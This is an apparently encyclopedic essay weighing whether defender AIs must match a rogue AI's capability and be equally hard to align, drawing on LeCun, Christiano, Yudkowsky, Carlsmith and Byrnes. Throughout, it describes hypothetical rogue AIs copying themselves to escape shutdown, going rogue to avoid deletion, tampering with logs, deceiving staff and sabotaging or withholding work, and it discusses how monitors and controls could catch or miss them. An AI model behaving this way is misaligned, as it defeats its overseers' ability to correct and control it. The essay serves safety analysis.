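# Must AIs that defend against a rogue AI be as capable as it is, and as hard to align?

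## What is the argument, and which hope does it challenge?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users, and against their intentions. A common hope is that well-behaved AIs will stop rogue ones, much as police stop criminals. One objection is that an AI might have to be about as capable as the most capable rogue to stop it, and people would first need a way to make such a capable AI trustworthy. If they had one, they would already have solved most of the problem they wanted defenders for.

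Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that works toward a goal by taking many actions in a row with little supervision. The agent starts copying itself from server to server without being asked, and when the staff shut one copy down, another is already running elsewhere. The company also has a security AI to find and remove the copies. The objection links the question of whether the security AI can do that job to the question of whether the company can trust it with the access the job requires.

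### Two versions of the hope

In a TIME interview on 26 January 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, expressed the hope that good AIs would stop bad ones. The interviewer asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. LeCun answered that whether the bad behaviour came from poor design or malice, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as societies have police or armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were free to download. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons although the police keep their legal monopoly.

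LeCun expects the good AIs to be smarter because good people have more resources. In June 2023 he told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" than bad actors and so will have more powerful AI. He also told TIME that open publication speeds up progress and keeps the bad actors behind.

LeCun had earlier proposed a different kind of defender in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun suggested answering a malevolent general AI with a narrow AI built only to destroy it. He argued that, given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because it could devote everything to the fight, while its opponent also had to work on taking over the world. He labelled the post as not really serious, but made the same claim without that label in an online exchange that The Next Web covered in October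 2019. In the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he also compares such defenders to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans.

OpenAI's founders relied on having many AIs, more than on having smarter ones, to defend against misuse. In its founding statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) called for AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The same day, The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) quoted co-chair Elon Musk as saying that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". When the journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Sam Altman, the other co-chair, replied that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good, and that "many, many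 AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'* reported that Musk repeated the idea at the Code Conference, a technology event, where he pictured an AI agent for everyone.

In the copying agent's case, LeCun's company wins because its security AI outthinks the agent. In the OpenAI founders' view, the agent meets other people's AIs wherever it goes, and there are too many to evade.

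Within a week, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that the debate over who would use a superhuman AI assumed that somebody could. If Dr. Evil really controlled a superintelligence, the post suggested, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since any control at all was more than anyone had a right to expect. The joke distinguishes the danger that someone will misuse an AI from the danger that nobody will be able to control it.

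### Rogue AI, misuse and alignment

In the same series of interviews in The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark distinguished rogue AI from malicious use, in which the AI completely obeys an owner who wants to do harm. LeCun's reply to TIME covers both cases, and so does Altman's to Levy, in which he mentions an AI that "goes off the rails" as well as one in Dr. Evil's hands. But a defender's prospects are very different in the two cases. If a criminal can make a powerful AI do as it is told, there is a way to make AIs that powerful obey, and the company's engineers can probably use it too. The copying agent gives them no such assurance, because its developers presumably tried to make it behave and failed.

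They failed at alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when those people cannot check its work. That last condition matters a great deal for a defender AI, an AI that people use to prevent, detect, contain or defeat a rogue. Suppose the security AI reads ten million lines of server logs overnight and reports that the network is clean. No engineer will reread the logs, so the company is guessing unless it has good reason to trust the report.

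The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in an essay on how rogue AIs might arise that the most likely ones are goal-driven, meaning they act to achieve goals they have been given. So a rogue AI need not be malevolent. It may copy itself only because a shutdown would leave its assigned task unfinished.

### Level and kind of capability

Capability means what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Capabilities differ in kind and level. Finding software flaws, persuading an employee to hand over a password, and spotting odd traffic in a network log are different kinds. The level is how difficult a task of a given kind the system can complete. For example, one AI may find only the software flaws a competent programmer would catch, while another finds flaws that experts have missed for years. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that exists at a given time.

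"As capable as the rogue" can mean that the defender has the same kinds of capability or that it reaches the same level in them. The forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* uses the first meaning, and allows that the defender's level may be higher or lower than the attacker's.

LeCun's narrow AI shows why the distinction matters. He compares it to a $30 chess toy, which beats most people at chess but can do nothing else. A security AI of that sort would be far narrower than the agent but more capable at the one task that mattered. However, a chess opponent has to follow the rules of chess, while the copying agent can stop exploiting a software flaw and email an employee for a password instead. A defender that understands only network traffic will not detect this. The breadth the defender needs depends on how many such switches the rogue can make and how many of them the company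 can block in advance.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the objection takes three lines:

1. Effective defenders must be about as capable as the rogue AI they face (the parity premise).
2. Aligning a defender is as hard as aligning any other AI of the same capability (the difficulty premise).
3. So relying on defenders against the most capable rogues presupposes that people have solved alignment at the frontier.

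The most natural reading of the parity premise is that the defending AIs must be as capable as the rogue AI in whichever kinds of capability decide the contest. The breadth of their capabilities also matters when the rogue can change which kinds those are.

Made-up numbers help check the logic. Suppose frontier AIs have a capability level of 100, and people can reliably align AIs only up to level 60. The copying agent is a frontier system, so its level is 100. The first premise implies that the security AI must also be at about level 100. The second implies that a security AI is no easier to align than any other AI at its level, so the limit of 60 applies to it too. The company therefore cannot have a defender that is both strong enough and aligned until people can reliably align AIs at about level 100, which would mean that frontier alignment had been solved.

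More generally, let *d* be the capability level that an effective defender needs and *a* the highest level at which people can align a defender. Defence works only if *d* ≤ *a*. Under the parity premise, *d* is roughly the rogue's level, and under the difficulty premise, *a* is the highest level at which people can align AIs in general. If the rogue is at the frontier, defence therefore works only if people can align frontier AIs in general. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must show either that *d* is lower than the rogue's level or that people can align defenders at a higher level than other AIs.

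The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that alignment gets harder as capability rises, since otherwise it would not matter how capable the defender had to be. The usual reason is that people can check a weak system's work but lose that ability as the system overtakes them. The second is that the rogue may come from the frontier. LeCun's remark that bad actors trail behind would contradict this, but it fits malicious use better than rogue AI, because a misaligned agent can come from the best laboratory itself, while a criminal gang may well be a year behind it. Even if the rogue did trail, at level 80, a company that could align nothing above level 60 could not match it with an aligned system.

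Others had already split the hope into two conditions, that the defending AI is aligned and that it is capable enough to win. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* says that people must learn to align the defensive AI reliably, and that it must keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned AI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio objects on both points to the idea that good AIs will win because good people outnumber bad ones. He argues that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well, and that good AIs may fail to find countermeasures in time even if they are the majority. The numbered argument adds that the more capability the defender needs in order to win, the harder it becomes to align.

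### Where the replies attack

Supporters of the hope can reply in three ways. They can argue that defenders have advantages that make up for lower capability, since the company owns the servers and can read their logs, cancel their passwords and cut the power. They can also argue that many weaker, better-understood AIs can pool their capacity, so that no single one has to match the agent. Both replies deny the parity premise. Finally, supporters can accept that the security AI must equal the agent but deny the difficulty premise, arguing that hunting for copies is a narrower job than most and that people can check its results more easily. A company that hopes to get good defensive work out of an AI it does not fully trust, by watching it closely, also denies the difficulty premise, because it believes a defender needs less alignment than other AIs of its level.

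The proponents themselves largely accept that the defenders would match or exceed the rogue AI. The good AIs that LeCun described in 2024 are smarter than the bad ones, and his narrow AI needed as much computing power as its target. In the 2019 exchange, the neuroscientist Tony Zador imagined "protector robots" that would guard humans against other robots, and presumed that they would be at least as well armed. Bengio, summing up that exchange, took the computer scientist Stuart Russell to be worried that the protectors would carry weapons and could also be misaligned.

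LeCun can accept that, because he does not think alignment is very hard. He told TIME that AI systems will be subservient however smart they become, since people set their goals, and he told The Hub that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe. He could grant all three steps and add that engineers will have solved frontier alignment by the time it matters. If he is right, there will be few rogues and plenty of good defenders. But the reason for optimism would then be the engineering. Police AIs offer no extra reassurance to someone who doubts that the engineers will succeed, because making those AIs safe depends on the same engineering.

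On the made-up numbers, aligned security AIs at level 60 can still deal with any rogue well below that level, and with a good deal of ordinary crime, so the argument doesn't show that defenders are useless. It also doesn't show that alignment is impossible, since the conclusion only states what a defence against frontier rogues would require. Defenders may even matter most once somebody has met that requirement. Bengio notes in his essay on rogue AIs that knowing how to build a safe superintelligent AI would not by itself prevent anyone from building a rogue one. A careless company could skip the known method, lose control of its agent, and depend on the aligned AIs of more careful companies to clear the agent's copies from everyone's servers.

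Even then, AISafety.info warns, a coordinated group of defensive AIs could end up with uncontested power. OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be widely distributed to avoid such a concentration. In August 2026, Altman was still warning against control of AI by a handful of companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

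## Why might a defender have to be as capable as the AI it opposes?

The most direct defence of the parity premise is *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post aimed at people who think developers can decline to build dangerous AI. The post argues that careful developers would still need protection from whatever less careful ones build, and that the AI protecting them would itself need dangerous abilities.

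The thesis concerns existential threats, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. According to the thesis, aligned AIs would need broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AIs they face to defend against such threats indefinitely without themselves damaging humanity's future. Under the proposed test, a defender that started with the attacker's resources should be able to do all the damage the attacker could. For example, a security AI with the copying agent's servers and passwords would have to be able to spread through the network just as the agent did. The argument's conclusion is that people cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI.

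The author admits to not having argued well for the thesis, which may be too strong as stated. The author also thinks the defender may need some kinds of capability that the attacker lacks. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, which allows that the defender's level of capability may be lower than the attacker's. If a defender can win with all the attacker's kinds of capability at a lower level, then a weaker AI can defend against a stronger one.

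### Three reasons for symmetry

One reason the author gives is that attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A hacker planning to exploit one weakness and a security engineer planning to repair them all both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks. The company's security AI will not recognise that a harmless-looking file transfer is the agent moving itself to another computer unless it understands how a program could do that.

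A commenter objected that very few people on either side understand computers comprehensively, and that most hackers and security staff work several layers above the hardware. The author answered that each side needs only the understanding its work requires, and that this is basically the same for both. That may be true of hacking, but it is less true of disease. Someone designing a lethal germ needs to know in detail how it spreads and kills, while someone making a good mask can stop germs without knowing about them. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith lists protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light, faster vaccines and cheap diagnostic tests among the defences that AIs could help develop. A vaccine does require knowledge of the particular germ, so how much knowledge the two sides must share depends on which defence people choose.

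Both sides also have to search for weaknesses. Defenders who can survive one loss may wait for an attack and then repair whatever it exposed, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, they have to find the weakness before the attacker does.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the company's software has 20 flaws, and that the agent and the security AI each have an independent 90% chance of finding any given one. The agent then has about an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw that the security AI missed. The security AI would have to find 99% of flaws to cut that to about 17%, so equal skill is far from enough in this case. But suppose instead that the flaws range from easy to hard, and each searcher finds every flaw up to the hardest it can manage. Then an equally skilled security AI that searches first will find every flaw the agent could have found. Real flaws probably fall somewhere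 between these two cases. In both cases a weaker searcher leaves openings, which is a good argument that a defender must be at least as capable as the AI it opposes when the defence consists of finding flaws one by one.

The author's remaining reason is an analogy with guerrilla war. An occupying army and a guerrilla force have different aims and strategies, but when their squads fight in a street, both need to shoot straight and work together. Similarly, a security AI and the agent it opposes can have different tasks overall and still need the same skills in a particular encounter. If the agent emails an employee to ask for a password while the security AI warns the employee not to send it, the two are competing at persuasion, and the better persuader has the advantage.

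However, the company can sometimes prevent that contest. If it replaces passwords with physical keys that staff plug into their machines, the employee has no password to send. Equal contests like this one are a reason to match the rogue AI's capability only where the defender can't avoid them.

The post's analogies with human conflict support the thesis less than they seem to. Terrorists and the security services that hunt them both use guns and look for weak points, but the services also need to track suspects, which terrorists mostly don't. Malicious hackers who change sides can become useful security staff, which shows that attacking skill helps a defender but not that defence is impossible without it. The analogies are also little evidence of how capable a defender must be, because the people on both sides have roughly the same range of ability. The gap between a frontier AI and a much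 weaker one might be larger than any gap between a criminal and the police.

The computing analogy gives reason to worry about defenders as well as rogues, because security professionals could write malicious software if they wanted to. Likewise, an AI that knows enough to protect a network probably knows enough to do it serious harm.

### Ruling out whole classes of weakness

The post also contains a good argument against its own thesis. A defender may be able to block a whole category of attacks without discovering any of them. People usually think defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to make sure that no weakness exists, while an attacker only has to show that one does. But proving a general claim doesn't require checking every case. For example, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) proves that the sum of two even numbers is always even, although there are infinitely many pairs.

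The author's example is formally verified software. Engineers specify exactly what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets that specification for every possible input. A separate program can check each step of the proof. One common attack sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for, so that the surplus overwrites something important. If the engineers prove that the program never writes outside its allotted memory, every attack of that kind fails, including those nobody has thought of yet. In the comments under *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, the author mentions seL4, the small core of an operating system, which its developers verified to rule out large classes of attack. The author calls this "an entirely different kind of action" from finding a flaw and exploiting it.

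If the company had verified its servers in this way, its security AI could be much worse than the agent at finding flaws, and the agent's greater skill would still gain it nothing in the verified parts of the system. Carlsmith thinks AIs could in principle transform the general level of security if they could verify enough of the world's code and if conditions in cybersecurity favour defenders enough.

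A proof covers only what the engineers described, though. If they forgot to forbid something, or if the hardware behaves differently than they assumed, the agent can still get in. It can also go back to manipulating the staff by email. Engineers can't prove that an employee will resist, because nobody has an exact definition of "cannot be manipulated" to check a person against.

Proving things about large programs is also difficult, and the AI that does it may have to be very capable at mathematics. A defender that rules out classes of weakness doesn't need the rogue's kinds of capability, but its job isn't necessarily easier. However, the company can do the work slowly, before any agent escapes, and a sound proof still holds against an agent far more capable than the AI that wrote it. A security AI that must anticipate each of the agent's moves has neither advantage.

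### Is matching the rogue enough?

The symmetry thesis sets a minimum for the defender's capability, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests a maximum. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. It is named after an argument in game theory, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark never hurts.

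*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives an example in which humanity accidentally loses 10% of its power to an AI. People divide the remaining 90% into nine groups with 10% each, and every group copies whatever the AI does. By symmetry, no group does worse than the AI, so humanity keeps about 90% of the total. The post contrasts this with a case where a rival's money triples every year while yours only doubles. At those rates, an AI that started with 10% would overtake everyone else in the sixth year and hold more than 90% after twelve years.

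The comments under *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* discuss how the thesis relates to strategy-stealing, the idea that the side with more resources can always fall back on copying its opponent's strategy. One commenter says that if terrorists secretly shot people to weaken the state, the state could secretly shoot terrorists, though it would usually have better options. The commenter adds that this assumes what the symmetry thesis tries to establish, because a defender can copy a strategy only if it is capable of carrying it out. In the post author's summary, the symmetry thesis means that the defensive AI must be at least as capable as any misaligned AI, and strategy-stealing means that it need not be any more capable.

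Let *r* be the rogue's capability level and *d*, as before, the level that an effective defender needs. The symmetry thesis, if it applies to level, implies *d* ≥ *r*, and strategy-stealing implies *d* ≤ *r*. If both hold, then *d* = *r*, and stopping a rogue at level 100 requires defenders at level 100 that also control most of the resources. If only strategy-stealing holds, defenders at level 100 are sufficient, but level 80 may be enough if they have easier methods than copying the rogue's strategy. If only the symmetry thesis holds, even level 100 may be too low.

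The author suspects that neither claim is entirely right, and unequal starting positions are a good reason to agree. Copying a rogue's strategy works when both sides have similar intermediate goals and turn resources into power at similar rates. A rogue that does not need living people could release a pandemic. Its opponents would gain nothing by releasing another and would have to stop the first, which may take more skill than starting it. Carlsmith argues in a talk that this problem could persist even after people solve alignment, because AIs that value beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose ground to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth for its own sake. In such cases, *d* is higher than *r*.

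Other inequalities favour the defender. The company decides how its network is built before the agent attacks, and it can cut the power. The author describes a contest in which the defender first has time to build and the attacker then responds to what it finds. The attacker can look for gaps, but only in what the defender chose to build. Where that choice matters most, *d* could be well below *r*.

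Time matters as well, and two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, have modelled it. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI prepares an attack on a second one, which starts its development later and prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, the defender can be up to 20 days behind and still win. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the defender loses even when it isn't behind. In one illustration from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the defender's lag is probably months while attack and defence each take days. The probabilities they assign make the attacker at least 92% likely to win.

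These probabilities only illustrate how the model works. Still, the inequality explains why a defender that is nearly as capable as the rogue may not be capable enough if it is several months behind and attacks take days. The model is simple, though. It has only two AIs and one round of conflict, and it assumes the defender starts preparing only once it has become powerful. In practice, a company that secured its servers a year earlier has effectively started before the attacker did.

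The rogue may also act before it is ready. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that a model expecting to be replaced within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of success. It might prefer a poor chance of winning to certain deletion. Defenders would need far less capability to match such an AI than to match one that had waited until it was stronger.

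### Yudkowsky's argument from pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also argues that weak defenders are not enough, but for a different reason: the size of the job rather than the strength of the opponent. He makes the argument in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the leading developer gaining the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He argues that building only a weak, safe system does nothing about the other five.

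He concludes that the first developers must use their AI for a pivotal act, a single action large enough to end the danger from later unaligned AIs. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He does not recommend this, but uses it to give a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of the list, replaces the term with "pivotal use".

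Yudkowsky then argues that no AI could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough for such an act. People can't stop every other developer by themselves, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Those people would therefore need an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do. He thinks weakness would no longer keep such an AI safe. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its design keeps it under control.

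He also doesn't think developers could give the AI only the abilities they want it to have. He writes that any method that produces a system capable of driving red cars also produces one that can drive blue cars.

This is not quite an argument for the parity premise, because a pivotal act happens before the rogue exists and has to overcome other developers. An AI at level 100 that destroyed the world's GPUs could stop anyone from building a rogue at level 200. But if Yudkowsky is right, *d* is still above the level at which an AI is too weak to be dangerous. People would have to align a dangerous AI before they could use it, so they couldn't rely on weak defenders even though the defender never has to match a rogue.

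The list gives too little support for the step from "can do what people cannot" to "too capable to be safe". A chess program plays better than any human and threatens nobody. Yudkowsky would say that stopping every AI developer on Earth takes much broader abilities than chess, and the red and blue cars are meant to show that such breadth brings danger. People disagree about how much training an AI in one skill improves its other skills in practice. By 2026, AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and their models improved fastest at those skills. But each new generation of models also tended to improve at many other things.

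### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided because aligned AIs can greatly reduce the danger without any particular act being pivotal. They can advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively.

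Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. The copying agent might earn money from freelance programming, use it to rent more servers, and break into machines whose owners never fixed a known flaw. If other AIs already do the freelance work for very little and have fixed the flaws, the agent will find it much harder to grow, even if it is cleverer than any of them. Carlsmith counts using up these opportunities among the useful things AIs could do, but he doubts that safety efforts would achieve the most there.

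None of Christiano's proposals requires an AI that could win a war against the rogue on its own. Using up free energy lowers *d*, the capability a defender needs, because it leaves the rogue less to grow with. Alignment research raises *a*, the highest capability at which people can align a defender. A convincing demonstration could persuade governments to stop a dangerous project before there is any rogue to fight.

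Christiano also thinks people could make good use of AIs' research, because in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic about whether people could check a powerful AI's proposals. If Christiano is right, an AI can be useful for alignment research before people have good reason to trust it.

Christiano also objects on political grounds that a laboratory able to destroy or restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still more likely to happen than human survival is by Yudkowsky's estimate.

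Christiano doesn't think weak defenders would beat a vastly stronger rogue AI. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere, but he doesn't expect such AIs to appear while everyone else's remain weak. He expects that before any AI can easily overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, somewhat weaker ones will have either transformed human research or killed people in "more boring ways".

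Carlsmith makes a similar point with the phrase "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Many people and AIs could each improve security a little, and together they might achieve what Yudkowsky wants from one dramatic act. But the improvements still have to add up to that much, and Christiano's list does not show that they would.

### Which comes first, usefulness or danger?

Christiano's reply depends on AIs that are strong enough to help but not yet strong enough to take over. *Continuity Assumptions* supports him by arguing that if AI capability grows continuously, some systems must fall between the weak and the dangerous ones. Such a system might be quite general and slightly better than humans in some relevant field, but still bad at planning how to kill everyone.

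A defender of Yudkowsky's position had already answered this idea in a comment, arguing that gradual growth is not enough because AIs must also become useful before they become dangerous. If they become dangerous first, people may be worse off than if AIs had become useful and dangerous at the same time.

Suppose AIs become useful enough to secure the world at level 70 and able to disempower humanity at level 90. People can reliably align AIs only up to level 60, as before. An AI at level 80 is then not reliably aligned, but it can do valuable defensive work and can't take over, so the company could use it under close watch. If the two thresholds were swapped, so that AIs became dangerous at 70 and useful enough only at 90, every AI that could secure the world would already be able to take over, even if progress were perfectly smooth.

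Carlsmith calls the favourable range a "sweet spot" and defines it partly by the precautions people take. Better precautions raise the level at which an AI could disempower humanity, and AIs can help improve those precautions, so the range isn't fixed. He isn't sure people will get to use the AIs in this range, especially for long. Some of these AIs may withhold their best work or sabotage it, and their owners will be tempted to use them to build stronger AIs instead of improving precautions. If capability rises from 70 to 90 in three months, there will be little time to secure anything.

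AIs already do some of this work. Carlsmith notes that they check other models' outputs during training and watch models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. So AIs can be useful before they are able to take over, but this doesn't settle Yudkowsky's challenge, which was whether they can be useful enough.

How much capability is enough also depends on how long the defence has to last. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which developers have learned to make AGIs obey their owners, nobody has performed a pivotal act, and the number of AGIs keeps growing. Sooner or later someone tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. Even if AIs have secured the world's networks, it can avoid them, build hidden self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and keep developing weapons until one works. Like the copying agent that switched from software to email,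 it changes its method of attack, but on a much larger scale. Defenders who had blocked every attack they knew of would still have to detect the factories.

A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining control over the world forever or keeping any other AGI from gaining control for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. The goal in the symmetry thesis is in between, since the defending AIs need not rule the world but must hold out indefinitely. If they only had to hold out for ten years, they could rely on precautions that a rogue would eventually get around, provided people used that time to learn how to align stronger AIs.

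In her review of Christiano's reply, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. She partly shares Christiano's dislike of "pivotal act", which she thinks brings in too many assumptions and drags the debate into politics. Such a defence system could be one large action, a worldwide network of monitors, or years of repairs, but people would still have to align an AI capable enough to be used in it. *Success without dignity* also avoids the "pivotal act" framing, and describes it as plausible that aligned AIs of roughly human level could come to greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

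### Which form of the premise survives?

The premise is too strong as a claim about kinds of capability. A mask maker doesn't need to know how to design a germ, and the engineers who verified seL4 did not have to find and exploit every flaw they ruled out. A defender does need to know something about how attackers work, or it will not know what to rule out. But the symmetry thesis holds only if every defence needs a defender that could do all the damage the rogue could, and neither the post's reasons nor its analogies show this.

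A defender needs to be about as good as the rogue AI at whatever they are competing over, and sometimes better, when it has to respond to the rogue's moves as they come and has no decisive advantage in numbers or resources. This applies to searching unverified software for flaws and to convincing an employee that a clever lie is false. It may well also apply to judging whether a more capable AI's plan is safe, and Bengio requires a guardrail AI to be as capable as the AI it guards. If the defender has already blocked a kind of attack, how capable the rogue is hardly matters.

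The company with the copying agent can therefore manage with a less capable security AI if that AI has fewer contests to win in real time. Before anything escapes, the company can verify the servers, replace the passwords, and fix the known flaws. It is unlikely to close off every route, though, and the agent needs only one that nobody thought of. On that route, a security AI at level 60 would face an agent at level 100 and would need some advantage other than skill to make up the difference.

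## What advantages could let a less capable defender win?

The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it can lose to an ordinary player if it starts without its queen. In a forum comment, Azulay offers this as an imperfect analogy for safeguards against a rogue superintelligence, in which each safeguard is like an extra piece for the human side.

The same reasoning can count against people. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more intelligent than humans could still win if they outnumbered people, held more resources and worked together. So *d*, the level of capability that an effective defender needs, depends on each side's other advantages. Many of a real defender's advantages, unlike an extra queen in chess, disappear if people don't use them in time.

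### What the defender starts with

The company with the copying agent owns its servers and has money to rent more. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a defensive AI may also have staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which a rogue may lack. The police can seize a machine or arrest a human accomplice. These resources can make up for some lack of skill. For example, a security AI with enough computing power to read every log in full may catch the agent when a more capable AI that read only a sample would miss it.

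More computing power doesn't help a defending AI that reads the crucial line but doesn't understand it. The defenders' advantage in resources also shrinks if the rogue has time to steal, since it can run on hacked servers and hire people with money from hacked bank accounts.

Time before the attack helps the company only if someone uses it to verify the servers and replace the passwords. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a comparison with firefighting in *Munk AI debate*, his 2023 post about a public debate on AI risk. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through cities, but the fire chief can't relax, because fire crews and building codes are what keep fires small. Similarly, the company can't use its expectation that the repairs will be finished in time as a reason to skip them.

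The company also knows its own systems, including which programs normally exchange data. It can plant fake passwords that no legitimate program would use, so that any attempt to use one sets off an alarm. An outsider would have to work out which passwords were real, but the copying agent worked on this network before it went rogue and may have written some of the software that is supposed to catch it. The company's knowledge may also be incomplete, since large companies lose track of machines they own.

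A less capable defender could also cut the power, since even a very intelligent AI can't run on a computer without electricity. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a news article about possible responses to a "catastrophic loss of control", begins with the old advice to turn a misbehaving computer off and on again. The company can cut the power in its own server room, but not to a copy it hasn't found, or to one in a foreign data centre whose owner won't cooperate. A hospital also can't switch off the machines that keep patients alive just because one of them might hold a copy.

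Other people and institutions can help with much of the defense. Employees report strange emails, banks freeze accounts, and other companies search their own servers once they know what to look for. But they have to believe the warning first, and the rogue AI may be telling them that the security AI is the one out of control. They are also slow, and a bank that takes two days to freeze an account is little help if the rogue AI empties it in a minute.

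### One lucky attack or ten careful steps

Suppose a rogue AI launches 100 attacks, and the defender has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the rogue needs only one success, the defender loses about 63% of the time.

*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* states this worry as a "single domain theorem": if offence can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true almost by definition. It is harder to find out whether winning in any one domain is enough for takeover.

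Suppose the rogue's plan requires ten steps, and the defender has an independent 10% chance of noticing each one. The rogue gets through all ten unnoticed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the defender notices at least one step about 65% of the time.

The same post gives an invented example of this kind, in which a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests and then hides spare copies of itself in other systems. One monitor detects unusual encrypted traffic, and another detects how much computing power the AI is using to copy itself. People cut it off before it can do much more. The story isn't evidence of how often this would work, because its writer chose the ending, but it illustrates why a weak defender benefits when the rogue has to do many things in a row.

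The right calculation for a real case depends mostly on what each side loses when it fails. The first calculation assumes that the rogue can fail 99 times and lose nothing. If each attack still has a 1% chance of success but also a 5% chance of letting the defenders trace the rogue and shut it down for good, the rogue's chance of ever succeeding falls from 63% to about 17%. That chance rises back towards 63% if the rogue has copies elsewhere that carry on after the defenders catch one. The ten-step calculation also assumes that somebody who notices the rogue can still stop it, but it may be too late if they notice only at step ten.

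The defender's odds also depend on whether its successes and failures are independent. If all 100 attacks are versions of one trick, a defender that can handle that trick will probably stop them all. But if a single log records all ten steps of the rogue's plan, the rogue can avoid detection at every step by tampering with that log.

A more capable rogue might have only a 1% chance of giving itself away at each step, and then the defender would notice a ten-step plan less than 10% of the time. To get back to 65%, the defender would have to make the rogue go through about 105 steps. Extra locks and approvals can add steps without making the defender any smarter, but a company can have only so many of them and still get its work done.

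### Byrnes's case that good AIs may still fail

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even if people knew how to build good AIs, those AIs could fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Offence may be easier than defence, people may not trust their AIs enough to let them act, and defenders may be short of resources. Some dangers may be preventable only by stopping anyone from building the bad AGI.

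Lack of trust would slow the company's response. Suppose the security AI reports that the agent is probably hiding in the payroll system, and asks to wipe that system. If the staff can't check the claim, they may spend a week investigating while the agent moves elsewhere. They would be right to hesitate, because a misaligned security AI could make the same request.

People could avoid the delay by letting the security AI act without permission. Byrnes thinks one of the few approaches that might work is to rely on friendly AGIs that aren't corrigible, meaning they wouldn't let people correct them or shut them down. But people would have to align such an AI properly the first time. His other candidates are to forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI, or to build an enormous defence system after an AI catastrophe. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient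 society would solve the problem. He also thinks the extreme measures are unlikely, partly because responsible people are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively.

The law also holds defenders back. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a defender that obeys its owners has to follow the laws its owners follow, while a rogue can ignore them. The paper compares defensive AIs with existing organisations. A private security AI could protect its client's servers but might have little right to touch anyone else's. An AI police force would have wider powers, but only on its own territory and only after the rogue had broken a law. It would never have grounds to stop a rogue that could take over by persuasion alone, without committing a crime. An AI army could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war.

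Owners can also be an obstacle. Developers who have lost control of an AI will probably welcome help, but the owner of a dangerous AI may not believe that it is dangerous, or may want it to take over.

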